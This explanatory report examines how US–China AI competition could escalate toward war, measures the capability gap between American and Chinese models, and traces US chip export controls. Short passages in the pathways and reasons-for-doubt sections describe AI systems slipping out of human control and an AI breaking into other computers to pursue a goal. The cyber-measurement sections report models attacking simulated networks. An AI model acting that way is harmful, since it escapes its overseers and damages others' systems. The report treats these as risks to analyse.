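# Mapping escalation risks between Chinese and American AI development

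## What escalation means and how AI progress could cause it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and each watches the other's progress. Some researchers in international security worry that this rivalry could lead to a confrontation that neither country intended. This could happen through escalation, which is a step by one state that makes a dispute more intense or wider.

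Such steps form a rough ladder with four rungs. The lowest is economic measures, such as tariffs, sanctions and bans on selling chips. The second is cyber sabotage, in which one state damages another's machines or software without open violence, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iranian uranium centrifuges. The third is conventional war, such as a missile strike on a data centre or a battle over Taiwan, and the highest is the use of nuclear weapons. States can skip rungs or climb back down. The top two rungs are roughly what *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls "strategic risks": increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war.

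Conventional war between nuclear powers is closer to nuclear war than it looks. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares war between nuclear powers to an auction, because the side that is losing on the battlefield can still bid by raising the risk of a nuclear exchange.

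### The AI terms

An AI trajectory is how a country's AI capability, the inputs behind it, and its use by industry and the armed forces change over time. Capability usually means that of the country's best frontier model, which is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. The input that outsiders can most easily track is compute, the computing power available for training and running models, which depends mainly on the number and quality of chips. Compute also links the Chinese and American trajectories. As the policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in Kreps and colleagues, American firms such as Nvidia, working with partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, make most of the world's advanced AI hardware. China's supply therefore depends partly on companies that Washington can pressure.

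Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Nobody knows when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that forecast timelines have shortened quickly since. In the RAND collection, Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Sarah Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years off.

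Superintelligence might come soon after AGI. If AI systems took over AI research, each generation could build a better successor faster than the last one did, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. A country that went through one alone might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to impose its will on the other. Much of the analysis below depends on whether leaders believe this.

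### Why states fight when war costs so much

A security dilemma arises when measures one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* lists weapons, alerts and alliances as the usual measures. American missile defence is an example. The United States wanted protection against missiles and left the treaty that limited such defences. Russia had to wonder whether its own missiles would still get through, and this seems to have encouraged it to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

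Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argued that rivals cooperate more readily when being exploited would do them little harm and exploiting the other side would gain them little. If they believe AI could give one side a decisive advantage, they expect both the harm and the gain to be larger. AI also makes a rival's intentions hard to judge, because a model that writes business software may also be useful to an army.

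Still, the security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. A frightened state can bargain instead of attacking, and war destroys things that both sides would rather keep. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that any theory of war between rational states must explain why they don't agree in advance on roughly what the fighting would have given them. He found two explanations that do this well.

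One reason two sides may fight is that they disagree about their relative strength. Fearon imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if both feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

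Russia and Japan came close to this in 1904. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If Russian confidence was 95 per cent (an invented figure) and the cost is still $20, Russia holds out for $75 and Japan for $30, a total of $105 when only $100 is at stake. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It couldn't simply tell the Russians, because they had no reason to believe it and explaining its war plan would have ruined the plan. In Fearon's account, bargaining fails in such cases because states have private information and a motive to hide or exaggerate it. AI creates plenty of both. Rivals mostly cannot measure capability held in private code and data the way they can count planes and missiles.

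The other answer is preventive war, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. This can happen even when both sides agree about who is stronger. The rising state would promise to behave well later in exchange for peace now, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States feared the bargaining power of an Iraq that dominated the oil market, though it didn't expect Iraq to invade US territory.

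This example uses invented numbers to show how the promise fails. The disputed prize yields 1 unit a year, and both states value each year's unit at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 units today. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 20 per cent chance from next year on. Each side loses 1 unit by fighting, whether or not it wins.

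- An even split for ever would be worth 5 to each side. War now is worth 4 to each, so both prefer the split.
- From next year the rising state can demand 90 per cent of the prize, because fighting would then get the declining state nothing better.
- By waiting, the declining state gets at most 1 unit this year and 0.1 a year afterwards, worth 1.9 in all. It attacks.

In general, the declining state does better by attacking now when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on the future, and c is the damage the declining state suffers from war. The formula assumes that the later demand stops short of the whole prize. Nuclear weapons raise c, and if it reaches 5 units, war now is worth nothing to the declining state, which does better by giving in even if the rival takes everything from next year on. Sabotage does the declining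 state much less damage than war, though, so the same reasoning may still favour a lower rung of escalation.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and rates commitment problems as the larger danger. Gradual shifts in power leave room for deals, but an intelligence explosion would shift power suddenly, which supports this ranking. Fearon also considered indivisible prizes but thought they were a weak explanation for war. Powell (2006) argued that they are really commitment problems. His point weakens some of the talk of an AI "race" with a single winner, because the winner could share the proceeds. The obstacle is that it couldn't convince anyone beforehand that it would.

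### Five pathways

Rendall and colleagues combine these ideas to argue against racing to superintelligence. They say a country that races runs three risks: that its rival wins, that the race starts a war, and that humans lose control of the resulting AI because each side did too little to make it safe. They don't think China is racing yet, and they fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. They advise the United States to put safety first, both on its own and with China, and to share what it learns, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

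The second risk, war, can come about in several ways. An escalation pathway is a chain of events through which a change in AI capability, or a belief about such a change, leads to a step up the escalation ladder. Five pathways recur in the debate. Each has five links, and it leads to escalation only if all five hold.

| Pathway | A capability changes | The rival notices or imagines it | The rival reads it as a threat | The rival can act | The act meets an answer |
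|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a decisive advantage | One side's AI research speeds up sharply | Spies report it, or rumour does | Leaders expect to be at the other's mercy | Sabotage or a strike could stop the project | The leading state hits back |
| Economic denial and retaliation | One side's AI begins to strengthen its army and industry | The other side tracks its models and chips | Officials fear a lasting loss of position | They control chips or tools that the first side needs | The first side imposes its own embargo, or worse |
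| Faster or automated decisions | An army hands warning or targeting to AI | The opposing army's sensors register unusual moves | Its software or staff infer an attack | It can respond within seconds | The first army's systems respond in turn |
| Sudden cyber advantage | A model finds software flaws far faster than before | The rival finds intruders, or assumes them | It fears for its power grid and command networks | It can hack back, or strike while its weapons still work | The first side retaliates |
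| Accident mistaken for an attack | An AI system malfunctions or slips out of control | The victim finds the damage | The victim sees intent | It can punish the suspected state | That state, having ordered nothing, answers what looks like aggression |

Fear of a decisive advantage stems partly from the worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Some analysts think advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every warhead, and so remove the threat of retaliation. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts this because a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to work at the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal, against an opponent who can add decoys or hide weapons elsewhere. To illustrate his point with invented numbers, if each of 1,000 independent steps worked 99.9 per cent of the time,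 the strike would still fail nearly two times in three. But fear of such a strike could cause escalation even if the strike itself would fail. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and the proposal called MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) aims to use that fear as a deterrent.

Economic denial starts at the lowest level of escalation. Brundage recommends chip cut-offs, tariffs and embargoes as penalties for breaking agreed AI safety standards, with triggers that everyone knows in advance. Without agreed standards, the same measures could easily look like an attempt to keep a competitor weak. The last step, from losing access to chips to escalating further, is the least certain, because a state may instead buy chips elsewhere or build its own industry. The risk remains because a large share of the world's advanced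 chips comes from Taiwan, whose status Beijing and Washington already dispute. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

Automation gives people less time to stop an escalation. Brundage describes a "flash war", an idea borrowed from the 2010 stock market flash crash, in which automated systems react to one another and do serious harm before people understand what is happening. A hotline may be too slow to stop one. Several governments have given assurances about keeping humans in nuclear decisions, but Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. They suspect that a weaker state that is losing ground would be the most tempted to do so.

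A sudden cyber advantage adds a reason to go first, because software flaws lose their value once the other side repairs them. In the $100 game, if striking first raises the chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent, each player needs $45 to stay peaceful, and the range of workable splits shrinks from $40 to $10. At 75 per cent, each needs $55, and no split works. Fearon thought this extreme case rare in practice, and expected first-strike advantages to cause harm mostly by leaving less room for a deal. He suggests in his 2025 chapter that mutual hacking could even calm matters a little, since a general who suspects intruders in his own systems will hesitate to start anything complicated.

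The same suspicion is dangerous after an accident. When a compromised network fails, its operators may not know whether an enemy or a fault in their own system caused the failure. Brundage counts an AI system breaking into other computers in pursuit of some goal among the plausible ways of losing control. This would leave real traces of an intrusion that no government had ordered. Attribution, establishing who was behind an attack and whether they meant it, takes time that leaders in a crisis may not have.

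### Multiplying the links

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the five links has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. Each step is then more likely than not, but the whole chain has only about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of holding. If each link has a 50 per cent chance, that falls to about 3 per cent. Readers can easily miss this in a well-told scenario, because each step sounds plausible when they reach it.

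Multiplying the average probabilities of the links in a chain of escalation understates the risk if the same conditions make every link more likely. Suppose an analyst estimates that each of five links holds 70 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying those estimates gives the whole chain a 17 per cent chance of completing. But suppose also that half of all years are calm, with each link holding 50 per cent of the time, and half are tense, with each link holding 90 per cent of the time. The chain then completes in about 3 per cent of calm years and 59 per cent of tense ones, which averages 31 per cent, almost double the first estimate. If a single fact settled all five links, the chain would be as likely as any one link, at 70 per cent.

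The steps that lead to escalation are probably correlated. A crisis over Taiwan would make each government watch the other more closely, assume worse motives, put forces on alert and feel less able to ignore an insult. Risk also accumulates over time. If the chance of escalation were 3 per cent each year, independent of earlier years, the chance of it happening at least once in ten years would be about 26 per cent.

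### Reasons for doubt

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons why leaders might not attack to stop a rival's superintelligence. Superintelligence exists only in theory, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not work, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks could end an AI programme. And the obvious target has nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine a government going to war over research that looks harmless. As a counterexample, they cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let a rival gain ground. They think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

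The nuclear objection seems the strongest of the three, at least for open war, but it applies much less to sabotage. The science-fiction objection is weaker than it was, at least in Washington, where a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI in 2024. But wanting to fund such a project does not imply being ready to bomb another country's.

It is also unclear whether the race exists. China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors associated with the United States have constructed almost all of that story. Washington has also been inconsistent, loosening its limits on chip sales to China while declaring that it must win. If neither government is racing for a decisive advantage, escalation driven by fear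 of a rival gaining one is much less plausible. Escalation through automation, cyber operations or accidents remains nearly as plausible, because it does not require anyone to believe in superintelligence.

Disbelief is also an unstable safeguard. It currently makes governments less likely to notice a breakthrough and less likely to see it as a threat, but one convincing demonstration could end both effects. Rendall and colleagues observe that the same complacency may lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control.

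## Measuring the gap between the best American and Chinese models

Two of the five pathways, fear of a decisive advantage and economic denial, begin with one government judging how advanced its rival is. Public estimates vary enough to support very different judgements. Those published in 2026 put the best Chinese models from about one month to eight months behind the best American ones, or from 1.4 to 15 per cent behind. Nearly all of them show the American models ahead. They differ mostly because the testers measured different things.

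### The estimates

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The data behind those figures run through December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose owners keep the parameters private, and finds that open-weight models lag by four months on average. This comparison measures a slightly different gap, although several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

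The US government estimates a longer gap. In April 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that the model was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated.

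Other estimates are percentages and sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March and called the gap "effectively closed". In the same month *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, put the gap at between 1.4 and 6.8 per cent, depending on the metric. In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence announced a record low of 3 per cent, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the firm compared scores on a single leaderboard, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models there were Chinese.

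Less than eight weeks later, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. In the article, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on a different index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 47, which is 28 per cent lower.

Comparing different tests of the same model removes some of the confusion. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), rates V4-Pro on hacking tasks, along with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability as well as cyber skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July. Barry's *Open-weight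 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis, estimates the lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on cyber skills only.

| Chinese model | Source | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek's own data, as CAISI reads them | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Cyber, software, science, maths, abstract reasoning | About 8 |
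| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Attack on a simulated network | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
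| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

V4-Pro is two, five, eight or more than seven months behind, and all four figures may be sound measures of different things. For example, V4-Pro got less far on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model at hacking in its own time. The network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. V4-Pro did better on short tasks, which don't require a model to keep a plan going. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and many short tasks. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag on cyber was six to ten months.

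### How an index combines tests

Averaging percentages across tests counts an easy test as much as a hard one. CAISI and Epoch both instead use item response theory, a method from educational testing, with AI models in place of students. It estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, by finding the values that best predict which models solved which tasks. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Epoch works with whole benchmarks and adds a second number for each, which measures how sharply scores on it rise with ability.

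CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May, V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. On a task with a difficulty of 800, V4-Pro should succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent of the time. On a task with a difficulty of 0, V4-Pro should succeed 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 99.9 per cent. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the harder task and less than one point on the easier task.

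Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling. One clear case in CAISI's results is PUMaC 2024, a set of advanced school maths problems on which V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4-Pro 44. People can therefore cite the maths results to argue that China has caught up, or the programming results to argue that it has not.

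Even with item response theory, the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight, and for V4-Pro two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, rest on one benchmark each. Those two benchmarks and PortBench, which makes up half of the software domain, together carry half the total weight. V4-Pro trails furthest on these three, and CAISI had to estimate the cyber score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so it didn't pick tests on the basis of these results, but a suite with less hacking and fewer abstract puzzles would have given a shorter lag.

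Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, sets the weights in its index by hand. Scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the index, and regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 is strong in those areas, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. This uneven performance probably explains much of the difference between a lag of six weeks on this index and about five months on the other.

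### Turning points into months

DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, has an ECI score of 144.6, which is 9.4 points below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a month earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, though another of its estimates gives 15. At those rates, the gap is roughly 7.5 to 8 months of progress.

Comparing release dates gives the same answer. V3.2's score falls between those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in late March 2025, and OpenAI's o3, released in mid-April, which were 7.5 to eight months old when V3.2 appeared. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimate is less precise than it looks, because Epoch's confidence interval for V3.2 (141.0 to 147.2) alone covers about five months of progress.

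On this index, then, a lead of 1 per cent represents more than a month of progress, because the best models' scores are all far from zero and close together, and the top score rises by only about a tenth in a year. The zero on such scales is also arbitrary, so comparing scores by percentage is a bit like saying that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C. On CAISI's scale, V4-Pro is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the deficit would be 20 per cent, although the models and the tests would be the same.

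LiveBench scores, by contrast, have a ceiling of 100. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated its 3 per cent gap by dividing a difference of 2.3 points by a score in the eighties. DeepSeek's model missed 14 per cent more points than Anthropic's. Neither percentage measures how long DeepSeek would need to close the gap.

Even Epoch's figures do not convert consistently between months and points. Epoch reports an average lag for open-weight models in 2026 of four months, or 8 points. At 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points would be 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. One cause of the mismatch is that the best models improve in jumps. When a new closed model scores much higher than earlier ones, the gap in points widens that day, but the gap in months stays the same because it measures only how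 long ago a closed model first matched the open one.

### Looking backward and looking forward

Almost all the lags so far are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If both sides advance at a steady pace, a gap of g points is g/a years looking backward and g/b years looking forward, where a is the leader's annual gain in points and b is the follower's. The two are equal when both sides advance at the same pace. For example, if the gap is 8 points and the leader gains 14 points a year, the backward-looking gap is about seven months. A follower gaining 10 points a year will need almost ten months to reach the leader's current level, while one gaining 20 will need less than five.

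The backward-looking gap leaves out everything the leader has done since passing the follower's level. Scaling01 shows this with Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful hacking model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, but a conversion from Anthropic's index gives about 161, compared with 155.5 for Kimi K3. Including it does not change the backward-looking gap, because K3 scores well below it, but the forward-looking gap is much larger. On the overall Chinese trend, a Chinese model would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out, with a 90 per cent range of about nine to 14 months. On Moonshot's or Z.ai's steeper trend, this would happen in late December 2026, after almost nine months.

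These dates depend on linear trends continuing and on which index is used. scaling01's trend lines show China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the lines never cross on the ECI. Chip supply and distillation could change either trend.

Company forecasts are no more consistent. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that the founder of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would catch up within the year. Yet *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report, quotes the company's co-founder Tang Jie as admitting early in 2026 that the gap might be widening. The company went public in Hong Kong in January, and its market value had risen roughly tenfold by July. Fearon's point about private information applies here, because the people who know most about a company's next model have a motive to exaggerate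 it, or to claim to be behind when they want more chips.

The forward-looking gap matters more to a government that fears a decisive advantage, because it estimates how long the rival could use its lead. A lag can also stay the same in months while the difference in ability grows. Models that do not reason step by step before answering improved by 6 ECI points a year, so a seven-month lag at that pace amounted to 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag is more than 8 points. If AI sped up AI research, a lag of the same length could mean a much larger difference in ability.

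### Sources of error

SPAR found that companies' self-reported scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. That difference is as large as most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. The inflation did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies, so it should roughly cancel when both sides' scores are self-reported. It doesn't cancel when a table compares a company's own score with an independent one, which is common because independent scores are scarce. SPAR tracked 447 models and 291 benchmarks, about 130,000 possible pairings, and could verify 194 of them.

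DeepSeek's figure of two months differs from CAISI's because of the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, not because its scores were inflated. CAISI reran one of the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported and got the same result. Moonshot's choice of benchmarks for Kimi K3 is similar. Its list has 35 benchmarks, including 24 for vision or agent tasks and none for cyber, and K3 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35. The Interconnects post *GLM-5.3* suggests that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because they directly affect its share price.

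The measured gap also depends on how the models are tested. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai had written for maths problems, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI's May results for V4-Pro include a test of abstract reasoning that its July results for GLM-5.2 leave out, which may partly explain why the measured gap fell from eight months to six.

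CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to measure their full ability, so the models it tested differed slightly from the ones the public can use. GLM-5.2 never refused a request to develop a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The measured gap in hacking between American and Chinese models is therefore larger than the practical gap for a criminal with an ordinary subscription, but it is a better guide to the gap for an intelligence agency with special access.

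The gap between open and closed models is an imperfect proxy for the gap between Chinese and American models. A figure for open-weight models excludes Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose weights are private, but can include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is American. Ahmed's article presents Epoch's cyber figure for open-weight models as if it described Chinese AI in general.

Because models come out at uneven intervals, the measured gap can change even when the labs have made no progress. V3.2 was 7.5 to eight months behind on the day it came out. Until a better Chinese model followed, the backward-looking gap would grow by a month every month, and then it would drop suddenly. Scaling01 therefore also fits trend lines through each country's best models, which puts China about six months behind at Kimi K3's release, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months when measured against the nearest models. Scaling01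 guesses that longer safety testing by American companies could hide another month of the gap.

The largest unknown is what models companies have but haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. CAISI's July figures give some idea of how much a restricted model can change the measured gap. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, the best public American model 41 and Mythos Preview 57. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap, from 19 points to 36. On a set of hacking puzzles, however, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and Mythos Preview 66.

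Chinese companies also hold back models and information about them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. Remler describes Chinese developers as opaque, and some of what the US government knows about them is classified. Each government can only guess at the other side's unreleased models. A cautious planner in Beijing would probably assume that the American lead is larger than public estimates, and how much larger would depend on the planner's judgement or fear.

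### The case against measuring the gap

Remler argues that the US government should measure what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, instead of focusing on how they rank against American ones, and publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each release. He reasons that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself endangers the United States whether or not an American system is better. He also says that policy based on rankings encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

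A test of Kimi K3 the following month supports him well. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model well below the American leaders. On the simulated network it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. In 41 attempts at writing exploits it never got its own code to run on the target, which the best models managed about 20 times. But it completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten. The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once someone gives it initial access. A lag in months doesn't show that a model anyone can download has reached this threshold. The threshold is lower than it sounds, because the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for tripping alarms, and a route that its builders had put there on purpose.

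However, it is hard to tell from a test score how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Leading Chinese models solve about half the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing software, and Remler infers that they are good enough for selective use in military intelligence analysis and planning. That is plausible, but nobody has shown what score on a software test makes a model useful to a general staff, and he concedes that unclassified sources cannot fully settle the question. He also relies on American models as reference points throughout, because independent tests of Chinese models are rare.

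Remler's chart "A Widening Cyber Gap" compares models on a single hacking benchmark, CyBench, up to April 2026. It has no data for DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and other recent Chinese models. AISI found that the cyber gap was narrowing. Both can be right, since a gap in points can widen while a gap in months shrinks, but Remler's chart is the weaker guide to 2026 because of the missing models.

The lag also affects how much harm a given ability does. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders who can use the best closed models can find and repair their own flaws before an open-weight model catches up. A Chinese model with Mythos Preview's abilities would be far more dangerous a month after Mythos Preview than a year after it. AISI puts the lag on cyber at four to seven months, and large organisations often take longer than that to update old systems.

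Which measure matters more depends on the pathway. An automated weapon or a runaway hacking agent is dangerous because of what it can do, however good the other country's models are, so Remler's approach suits those cases well. Fear of a decisive advantage is about how far apart the two countries are, so a list of absolute abilities can't replace an estimate of that gap.

Leaders may not rely on either kind of measurement. On a visit to Washington described in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian kept hearing that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could safely slow down. When Qian asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that impressions of China's electricity supply, talent and data influence this debate more than benchmarks, which have consistently shown China behind. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the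 3 per cent figure as the lowest on record, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone in Washington who already believed that China was about to win. If no lead counts as large enough, a more accurate estimate of the gap will not by itself make the leading country feel safe.

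## US chip export controls and the routes by which China catches up

The United States tries to keep its lead in AI mainly by controlling which chips Chinese companies can use. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The bureau wanted to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to Taiwanese manufacturers as well as Californian designers.

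### Four years of changing rules

Nvidia responded to the first limits by selling China chips that fell just within them. In October 2023 the department changed the limits to stop those sales, and in December 2024 it tightened the controls again. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set stricter checks for factories that make or package chips to other companies' designs. Analysts had found a part from TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip manufacturer, inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply.

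The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer. It also declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) traces the difference between the two administrations' policies to assumptions about AGI. Biden's officials thought that a Chinese lead in AGI could be irreversible, while Trump's gave more weight to American sales abroad.

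In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions that include testing by a laboratory in the United States, a 25 per cent duty, and a cap on shipments to China at half of what American customers received.

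Some officials hoped that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would slow its drive to build its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing may have expected the same effect, because it discouraged companies from buying them. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May 2026 that Washington had cleared ten buyers but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. Chinese officials also worried that someone might tamper with the chips as they passed through the United States. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, called exports to China "minimal".

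That description soon went out of date. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Reuters reported that another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that stockpile would be worth $18 billion, far more than the reported sales, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold or the estimate is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China, but did not explain why. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, who said that China had already refused most of the chips.

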